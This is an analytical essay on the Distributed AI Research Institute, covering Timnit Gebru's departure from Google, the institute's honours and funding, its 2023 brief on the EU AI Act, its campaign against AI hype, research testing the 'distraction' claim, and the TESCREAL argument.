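# Influence and track record of the Distributed AI Research Institute

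## The institute, its honours, and how it compares with AI Now and similar bodies

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a small nonprofit in Oakland, California, that studies the harms of artificial intelligence and tries to build alternatives to the systems large companies sell. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it in December 2021, a year after she left Google in a public dispute. Its researchers have become some of the best-known critics of the AI industry. They argue that companies oversell AI, that the pursuit of human-level AI rests on a dubious set of beliefs, and that the industry depends on exploited workers who label and moderate data. It is much easier to document the researchers' prominence than to show whether they have changed a law, a company's practice or anyone's working conditions.

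Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, received political asylum in the United States and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford in 2017. She worked at Microsoft Research, then joined Google in 2018, where she and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team. In 2020 she and five co-authors submitted a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said Gebru and her co-authors had not waited for internal review and had ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use.

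Gebru replied by email that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and set up a more open process; otherwise, she would agree a leaving date. Google answered that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. She had also written to an internal list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people, and the Social Science Research Council's profile *Timnit Gebru* gives her complaints about discrimination as the reason for the firing. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In a memo quoted by SiliconANGLE (2021), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts her departure had raised. By the time DAIR opened, its founder was already famous well outside her field.

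### Aims, staff and work

Gebru chose to launch DAIR on the anniversary of her departure. In the announcement, DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she said that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth" and described a place where researchers could set their own agenda away from the large technology companies. DAIR is less hostile to AI than its reputation may suggest. It holds that AI is not inevitable and that its harms are preventable, but also that AI can benefit people when those it affects have a say in how it is made.

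The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, a grant record, divides the institute's work into three lines. The first, "Data for Change", gives historically marginalised groups data to support their arguments for change. An early project of this kind applied AI to aerial images of South Africa. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the analysis suggested most of the vacant land in one region crowded with poor people had become wealthy housing between 2011 and 2017. The second line develops ways of doing research that do not exploit the communities under study. The third, "Alternative Tech Futures", imagines and designs other kinds of technology, and includes the Possible Futures workshops that Dylan Baker runs.

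Baker, the lead research engineer, had worked under Gebru at Google, according to DAIR's profile *Dylan Baker*. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who also came from Google's ethics team, directs research. Both joined in February 2022. Some accounts give February 2023, but *MIT Technology Review* wrote about Hanna's move in October 2022. The rest of the team works across North America, Europe and Africa, and some members are part-time. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, for instance, is a co-founder of the translation company Lesan and, as a DAIR fellow, develops the institute's tools for analysing social media in Tigrinya, Tigre and Amharic.

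### What would count as influence

People who call an institute influential often conflate different things, including recognition and uptake. *Recognition* means the prizes, grants and places on lists that others give to DAIR or its staff. Establishing it requires the announcement, the stated reason and some idea of who made the choice. *Uptake* means that people outside DAIR use its terms, findings or arguments. Establishing it requires a document in which they do so, and they must have drawn on DAIR rather than on someone who made the same point earlier.

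An *effect* is a change in law, company practice, working conditions or measured public attitudes that happened at least partly because of DAIR. Showing one requires the most evidence. The change must have a date and some trace that ties it to the institute, such as a legislator who credits DAIR or a phrase that appears in no one else's proposals. One also has to know who else was pushing for the same thing.

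The main difficulty is that Gebru's three best-known papers are all older than DAIR. "Gender Shades" (2018), which she wrote with Joy Buolamwini, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and found that it failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. "Datasheets for Datasets", which circulated from 2018, proposed that every dataset should come with a document explaining how and why its makers put it together. "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that Google's managers objected to, came out in March 2021, nine months before DAIR launched. When a regulator or a journalist cites one of these papers, the credit belongs to Gebru, her co-authors and arguably their employers at the time. But journalists who cite them usually introduce her as the founder of DAIR, so the institute gains a reputation from work it did not do.

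### The honours

*Fortune* named Gebru one of the world's 50 greatest leaders in 2021, before DAIR existed, and *Nature* named her among ten people who shaped science that year. She joined the TIME100, *TIME* magazine's annual list of influential people, in spring 2022, when the institute was less than six months old. These three listings provide little evidence about DAIR. In 2023, Gebru was named to the Carnegie Corporation's Great Immigrants list, the BBC's 100 Women and the first TIME100 AI, a separate list for the AI field. Milagros Miceli, who leads DAIR's research with data workers, joined the TIME100 AI in 2025. Her listing is the only one of these that didn't go to Gebru, and it is better evidence about the institute than the 2022 TIME100 because it recognises research she did there.

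*TIME*'s editors choose the people on the list by their own judgement of who matters and publish no criteria for inclusion. A listing shows that editors at a large general magazine thought readers should know about the person. It does not imply approval, since the 2023 AI list also included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose claims DAIR's staff spend much of their time attacking. Being listed may also increase a person's influence, because reporters and conference organisers consult such lists when they need a critic.

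The 2026 Right Livelihood Award is a more significant honour. The Swedish-German philanthropist Jakob von Uexkull created the award in 1980, after the Nobel Foundation turned down a proposal for two new prizes. Before this year, 203 people and groups had received it, according to Right Livelihood's *Press Kit*. This year an international jury chose four laureates from 200 nominations in 72 countries, as ABC News reported in *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The citation in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours Gebru "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency".

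The second half of that citation seems to describe DAIR's own programme, so the institute can reasonably claim a share of the credit. But the jury gave the prize to Gebru, and the foundation behind it shares her outlook. Its director, Ole von Uexkull, praised the laureates for rewriting rules that autocrats, patriarchs and "Silicon Valley's most powerful men" had assumed were theirs alone. An award from this foundation shows high standing among people who already want power over technology spread more widely. The same award from an industry body or a government would be more surprising, and stronger evidence of DAIR's reach.

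### Money

Grants are also a form of recognition, and they limit what DAIR can do. The institute started with $3.7 million, according to SiliconANGLE and Tech Brew. The launch announcement listed the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as funders; press reports added the Rockefeller Foundation. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) puts its contribution at nearly $200,000. Reporters had already named the foundation as a backer in December, so this money may well be part of the $3.7 million, and the two figures cannot safely be added.

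DAIR was not a separate legal entity at first. It was a project of Code for Science & Society, a nonprofit that handles money and administration for smaller groups, and the early grants went through this sponsor, according to MacArthur Foundation records. The 2025 grant went directly to DAIR and was worth $800,000 over 22 months, or about $436,000 a year, which would pay for a handful of researchers. It is general operating support, so DAIR decides how to spend it. These sums give a minimum for the institute's income but not its yearly budget, because other donors may have given more and the start-up money had no published timetable.

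Gebru has openly acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement. In a *Guardian* essay at the time of the launch, quoted by Tech Brew, she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, and that antagonising a funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. Her solution was to earn more from consulting on AI ethics. That might leave DAIR with the same problem, since it would want to criticise many of the organisations able to pay for such advice.

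Gebru also treats working with limited resources as a research principle. In an interview with Megha Satyanarayana of *Scientific American*, *Timnit Gebru* (2026), she said that work which assumes unlimited data and chips does not excite her, and that nobody can innovate that way. The Ethiopian and Eritrean language tools fit this view, but they reach far fewer people than a Google product does, which matters when judging their effect.

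### AI Now and the other institutes

The closest comparison is with the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded at New York University in 2017 and which is now independent. Both institutes hold that a few companies have too much control over AI, and both distrust the companies' promises to regulate themselves. AI Now mostly writes policy analysis for officials and legislators, while DAIR, which employs engineers as well as social scientists, collects data, builds software and runs workshops. Much of DAIR's output is for people affected by AI systems or for the general public.

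AI Now also has closer ties to government than DAIR. In November 2021 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency for competition and consumer protection, appointed Whittaker and two of her AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, as advisers on AI. Kak and West went on to run AI Now, and few research groups have leaders who have worked inside a regulator.

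AI Now's arguments have also been used in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks business lobbying in the European Union, used AI Now's conclusion that "There is no AI without Big Tech" in its investigation *Byte by byte* (2023) to explain why so few firms dominate the market. DAIR also works on this subject, but its advantage is first-hand material that a policy organisation would not normally gather.

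Data & Society, in New York, is closer to a conventional research centre. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes it as a research and policy organisation that believes empirical evidence should directly inform how governments and companies develop and govern technology. Policy is more central to its stated mission than to DAIR's, though both emphasise the people whom technology affects most.

The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on "Gender Shades", is more like a campaign. It raises awareness through storytelling, collects reports from people harmed by AI, and lobbies for federal and industry rules. It shared a fiscal sponsor with DAIR, Code for Science & Society, through which both received MacArthur Foundation money.

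The Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, seeks to influence lawmakers more directly than the other two. It brings experts together, commissions legal opinions and drafts recommendations for particular bills. In early 2022 it published an opinion on the European Union's AI Act by the law professor Lilian Edwards, along with 18 recommendations of its own. In 2023 it published papers on general-purpose AI and on who in the supply chain should be responsible for what, then condensed this work into a briefing for the final negotiations (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023). DAIR's best-documented attempt to shape a law also concerned the AI Act.

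### The 2023 brief on the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants would count as "high-risk" and be subject to heavy duties, while a spam filter would be subject to almost none. The developer of a model with no fixed purpose, such as the one behind ChatGPT, would therefore have no duties, and whichever company later adapted the model for a high-risk use would bear them instead.

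In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (April 2023), Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues urged lawmakers to close this gap. They asked for a broad definition that covered more than chatbots, and for rules that apply from the development stage, because a model that is biased or leaks private data stays that way however it is later used. They also wanted to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard disclaimer. They warned against narrow benchmarks that companies could treat as a formality, and called for wide consultation.

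DAIR's part was substantial. The Mozilla Foundation named eight leaders: Kak and West of AI Now, Hanna and Gebru of DAIR, Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, Mehtab Khan of Yale and the independent researcher Zeerak Talat. AI Now's announcement also put its own two people first, while the brief's contact list begins with Gebru and Hanna. The brief is most fairly described as a joint project to which DAIR and AI Now each committed their two most senior people.

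Another 57 individuals and institutions signed. Some came from a camp that worries about catastrophic risks from advanced systems and that DAIR's staff usually oppose, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two weeks earlier, Gebru had rejected the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but the two sides agreed on the narrow question of whether developers should have legal duties.

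The final law includes a good part of what the brief called for. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the act, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Makers of the most capable models must also run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against intrusion.

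The EU AI Act followed the brief less closely on other points. Kak wanted general-purpose models to count as high-risk, but they do not by default. The definition of these models is also narrower in practice than the brief advised. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, which excludes the simpler statistical models that the brief wanted to include.

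The disclaimer survives in part. According to *Article 25* in the same European Commission edition, a company that turns another provider's system into a high-risk one can normally demand help and documentation from that provider. The original provider owes neither if it has clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk. The duties in Article 53 have no such exemption, so the loophole is smaller than the one in the member states' draft.

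Judging by the dates, DAIR was probably not responsible for much of this. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, before DAIR existed. Uuk has an interest in this account, but the official record supports the rest of the chronology. The Slovenian government, then chairing the Council of member states, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately in November 2021. France pressed the matter in 2022, and by the end of that year the Council had agreed on some duties for developers. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended the Council's definition. Mozilla Foundation staff published a separate brief on the loophole, and the Dutch group ALLAI argued against leaving such systems out in *General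 Purpose AI & Foundation Models*.

Parliament's position had also shifted. By March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were proposing high-risk status for systems like ChatGPT. In June, two months after the brief, Parliament adopted a weaker position that set particular duties for "foundation models" without labelling them high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the retreat to industry lobbying. It counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023 up to mid-October, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, 84 of them with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Meeting counts measure access more than persuasion, but these suggest that a single research brief was a small part of what policymakers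 heard.

In late 2023, the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha made a further push to dilute the rules, using their access to their own governments (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). The duties on developers survived in reduced form. The brief may have helped by giving sympathetic negotiators a list of respectable names to cite. NBC Washington carried *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*, and Tech Policy Press covered the brief in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. The brief therefore received press attention and supported an argument that many groups won together. Attributing the outcome to DAIR would require a negotiator who credits the brief, or a clause that came only from it.

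The most likely candidate for such a clause is the duty to document a model's training. Gebru and colleagues recommended building on existing templates such as "Data Sheets". If European officials drew on that idea, they were drawing on a paper Gebru co-wrote in 2018, three years before she founded DAIR.

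## The campaign against AI hype

In the spring of 2023, while Gebru and Hanna were urging the EU to regulate general-purpose models, they were also making a broader public argument that the AI industry depends on hype. They use "hype" to mean claims that benefit those who sell AI systems by overstating what the systems can do or presenting their spread as inevitable. The argument contains several claims that need different kinds of evidence, and some have held up much better than others.

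### What DAIR argues

The simplest claim is that AI systems are worse than their makers say. Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She also criticized the research in her June 2026 interview with *Scientific American*, calling her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and saying it neglects basic practices, such as keeping a model's training data out of its tests. A model tested on its training data can score well by recalling answers it has seen.

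DAIR's staff also argue that talk of superintelligence is a form of marketing, even when it comes as a warning, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI*, that she hears in such talk a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She has also argued that claims that chatbots are conscious amount to free advertising (*when you talk about these systems as conscious*).

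Gebru says the talk also has a legal use, because executives lobby for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws. In an October 2026 headline, the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) made her point that companies must not use "the model got out of control" as an excuse. Courts know how to handle a company that sold a defective product, but it is less clear whom to sue if a machine escaped its makers.

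Campaigners also argue that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions and exploited labour, and that AI's spread is a choice. The AI Now Institute makes the second point too. Its paper *The AGI Mythology* says that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks, adds "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

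Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up their warnings because of coming share sales and defence contracts, then added that the companies were now using the same warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. If the marketing claim explains both decisions, it is hard to test. A warning can also be true even if it serves the company's interests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that many academics and civil society figures signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk without sharing the interests of AI company executives. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company.

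Events have given the legal claim more support. On 29 September 2026 Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei and other executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. AI executives had spent the preceding weeks warning that their products might prove destructive. The signing is roughly the outcome that Gebru says such warnings are meant to produce, although the sequence alone doesn't show that anyone planned it.

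### From an open letter to a book

The campaign first reached a large audience by responding to a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter, published on 22 March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support. Four of the paper's authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected on 31 March.

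They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which DAIR published on its website, they said the harms came from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

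The press clearly picked up the story that researchers cited in the letter had criticized it, with coverage in outlets as different as Fox Business and PC Gamer. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* added that the Musk Foundation had been the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to DAIR, because Gebru was the only one of the four who worked there.

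Later that year Hanna and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the case at more length in a *Scientific American* essay, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". The editors of *Nature* had made a similar argument that summer, writing that doomsday talk encourages an arms race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

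This argument predates DAIR. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, and the law professor Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* in 2016 that misplaced fears about AI could divert effort from its actual effects. Gebru, Hanna and Bender repeated the argument in many places after ChatGPT made AI front-page news.

Their most regular outlet is the podcast "Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000". It grew out of an April 2022 group chat in which Hanna, Bender, Gebru and Mitchell discussed how to answer long pieces of hype, such as scientific papers. Hanna and Bender take a document and mock it passage by passage, as the characters in an American television comedy heckle bad films. In the episode *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), they went through recent posts by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg on "superhuman AI", after Sam Altman had announced that the singularity was already here.

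The podcast's newsletter is more practical. In spring 2026 it covered a 24-hour walkout at the news organisation ProPublica, where managers had refused to rule out AI-related layoffs, and explained why patients should refuse to let a doctor record them. This coverage is some of the campaign's most useful work because it deals with particular systems and with decisions that somebody can still change.

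In 2025 Hanna and Bender turned the argument into a book, *The AI Con*. According to the podcast Voices of VR, the book argues that AI is an automation technology designed to consolidate power. The book also treats "AI" as a sales term, a point Hanna repeated at a Toronto event in June 2026, according to an attendee's account, *A Discussion with Alex Hanna, Author of the AI CON* (2026). Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the term to the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who needed a label that would group diverse problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics.

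The history is a good reason to ask which system a company means when it says "AI", and to ask critics the same question. If the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, the claim that "AI doesn't work" is as empty as the claim that "AI will change everything".

The book also accuses the press of complicity. The science journalist John Horgan repeated the charge in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* and listed news organisations that have partnered with AI companies, among them *The Guardian*, the Associated Press and *The Washington Post*. Gebru had complained to Angwin, of the news site The Markup, that journalists who should check Silicon Valley's power were adding to it. Yet the campaign depends on the same press. Gebru and Bender wrote for *The Guardian* in June 2026, and that autumn Gebru gave a series of interviews around her Right Livelihood Award and her new book,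 *Deep Unlearning*.

Journalists use the argument. KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* presented Hanna and Bender as "AI hype busters". In spring 2026 the BBC article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them" quoted Bender on the industry's "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)). *National Geographic* also quoted her on AI as a pitch to venture capitalists (Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026)).

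But being quoted is a weak form of influence. Reporters need a sceptic for balance, and they may write the same article whoever fills the role. Better evidence of influence would be sales or audience figures, or an editor saying that Hanna or Gebru had changed how a newsroom covers AI. The podcast had reached episode 78 by May 2026, but the number of episodes is little evidence of how many people listen.

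### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Researchers have tested only one part of the argument by experiment, the distraction claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites Hanna and Bender's essay as a source of the claim. The essay therefore shaped at least one academic study, although the study's result went against the claim.

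Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

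The existential headlines raised fear of catastrophe. Ratings of AI's ability to cause one rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result partly supported the critics. In the second experiment, existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though after correction for the number of tests the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop, and in the first, existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings,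 since Hoes and Gilardi found no reliable distraction effect but did not prove that none occurs.

The experiments also measured how individuals rate dangers, while Gebru is worried about how institutions divide limited resources. A person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a legislature has a limited number of hearing days and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 overview, makes this distinction. It counts the result as evidence against a simple theory about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

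Swoboda and colleagues tried to answer the institutional question by argument. They broke the distraction claim into four supposed effects of existential-risk talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether the talk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. They noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that AI ethics groups had continued to receive money. They judged the claim "largely unsupported" but allowed that some trade-offs were possible.

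One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, though their reasoning doesn't depend on that. In January 2025 they could say, as part of their argument, that there was little evidence that companies consistently framed the debate around future risks. That claim is harder to maintain since September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. A proper test would compare hearings, staff and grants before and after extinction became a mainstream subject.

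DAIR's focus on concrete harms has better support as advice to campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. It is therefore a poor recruiting message, but it is also less likely to draw public attention away from concrete harms than the critics fear.

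### Unreliable is not the same as incapable

DAIR's statements about capability are easier to check because they have dates. In March 2023 Gebru and her co-authors dismissed the risks of "imagined 'powerful digital minds' with 'human-competitive intelligence'". In June 2026 Gebru said that nobody can innovate by assuming unlimited data and chips. In October she spoke of "faulty, unreliable systems".

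In early November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem shows that, for yes-or-no questions and on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the problem, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof-checking program Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have worked through and understood it.

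This is a counterexample to the June statement, at least if "innovate" includes proving new theorems. Gebru may have meant that brute force is an inelegant way to do computer science, which is a matter of taste. Her complaint about testing models on their training data doesn't apply either, because nobody had a proof for the system to memorise. As for the 2023 statement, "human-competitive" is now accurate for some mathematics, though a proof doesn't settle whether such a system has a "mind".

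Gebru told Duran in an interview released on 5 November that "magical machine gods don't exist". That is true, but it is a very weak form of scepticism, because a system can fall far short of a god and still do work that experts had failed to do.

The October statement is better supported. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. A month earlier, the firm had put the figure at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures exclude the questions the models answered correctly, so they are not overall error rates. But they mean that users who ask about something obscure will often get a confident wrong answer from products that companies sell as sources of information.

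The same tests are evidence against the idea that such guessing is built into the technology. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it could not answer, and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), gives some support to the critics' doubts about AI's economic benefits. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the spending goes on imports, and calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The economic revolution that some executives promise is still a forecast. But these findings are weak evidence about what the models can do, because a firm may need years to reorganise its work around a new tool.

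*Often unreliable* and *not capable* are therefore separate claims, and DAIR's staff tend to conflate them. How much unreliability matters depends on how hard the answers are to check. A model that fails many times can still be extremely useful for proofs if a program can verify each step, but one confident mistake about a drug may be enough to harm a patient who can't check the answer.

### The charge of denial

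Critics have accused the campaign of refusing to examine the technology. The writer Steven Johnson answered Gebru's attack on a *New York Times* article about language models by saying that taking them seriously is "not just 'AI hype'". Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, makes the same charge against the left as a whole, arguing that it has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once, and has ceded to the right the debate over a technology that may upend billions of working lives.

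This applies the distraction argument to the people who make it. If AI can do a job well, telling workers that it is a con leaves them unprepared. Hanna and Bender's answer is that managers who believe in AI can dismiss people whether or not it works, as the ProPublica dispute illustrates. That answer addresses layoffs caused by hype, but it is less help to someone replaced by AI that does the job well.

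*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, raises a different objection, based on a familiar rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Calling extinction speculative doesn't answer this objection, because the rule is meant for speculative dangers. Gebru's reply is closer to a claim that a different danger deserves the attention. She recalls that in 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and that he said it would not kill every single human but AI could.

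Bender rejected the accusation of denial in January 2026 in "Resistance Isn't Denialism", a piece for the podcast's newsletter. That August, Bender and Muldowney (2026) went further in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, calling the middle ground "untenable". They say they are criticising the systems, the companies and compliant governments, not the morals of individual users. They accept that people turn to chatbots because of real unmet needs, but deny that this makes the product effective or worth its drawbacks.

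Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take something like that middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Kapoor and Narayanan are critics of AI hype who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that don't work. Yet all three researchers call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

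Kapoor and his co-authors take a position that fits both the proof and Furman's figures, a claim neither the boosters nor DAIR can easily make. Their position also keeps much of what DAIR wants. They call for reformed institutions and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and one can accept all of this without believing that the models are bad at what they do.

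The campaign has not won over some politicians it might have expected to persuade. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known figures on the American left, hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the panel as the latest stage of his "descent into doomerism". After the November midterms they welcomed voters' rejection of new data centres, which suggests that AI's spread is less inevitable than its sellers claim. But in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), they complained that leading Democrats had taken the result as a reason to move closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" campaigners.

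## The TESCREAL argument

Gebru accuses "AI safety" campaigners of exaggerating. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also argue that the people who fear AGI and the people racing to build it share a worldview that descends from eugenics. They set out the case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", which the online journal *First Monday* published in April 2024.

Unlike Gebru's three best-known papers, the TESCREAL paper dates from her years at DAIR. Before it appeared, Gebru recalled at Truthdig's public event *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that she had approached Torres with a plan to write about eugenic thinking in the pursuit of AGI. The draft kept stalling because the same few people belonged to so many overlapping movements, and Torres proposed the acronym to avoid listing the movements every time. Torres was an active member of these movements from 2009 to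 2019, according to Torres's *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026).

### The seven beliefs

Torres explained the acronym in an earlier article, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The letters follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- Extropianism: an early, libertarian form of transhumanism that put its faith in endless growth and free markets.
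- Singularitarianism: self-improving AI will bring change too fast for humans to follow.
- Cosmism: people will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: people can learn to reason better, and should. The movement grew up around the blog LessWrong.
- Effective Altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good with limited resources.
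- Longtermism: what happens in the far future matters enormously to what we should do now.

Torres presents longtermism as the view that the far future should be the world's top priority. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan's critical essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, defines it as the view that effects on the far future are one of the most important considerations in ethics. Brennan's version is much easier to accept, and many more people would count as longtermists under it.

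### From eugenics to AGI

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) writes that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. Their account begins with Francis Galton, the scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted people they judged fit to have more children and those they judged unfit to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people under such a programme from 1909 to 1979. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics and date a second to the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing human traits within a single generation, by personal choice.

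The biologist Julian Huxley was a link between eugenics and transhumanism. He promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Ben Goertzel is the connection to AI, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a lay guide to the paper. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, aimed at "transhuman AGI", and published a cosmist manifesto in 2010. Gebru had expected a loose association with eugenics and was surprised by how direct it was.

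Gebru and Torres also claim that the old prejudices survived. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later a founder of longtermism, told an Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for the racial slur in the message but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that took points off people with an IQ of 100.

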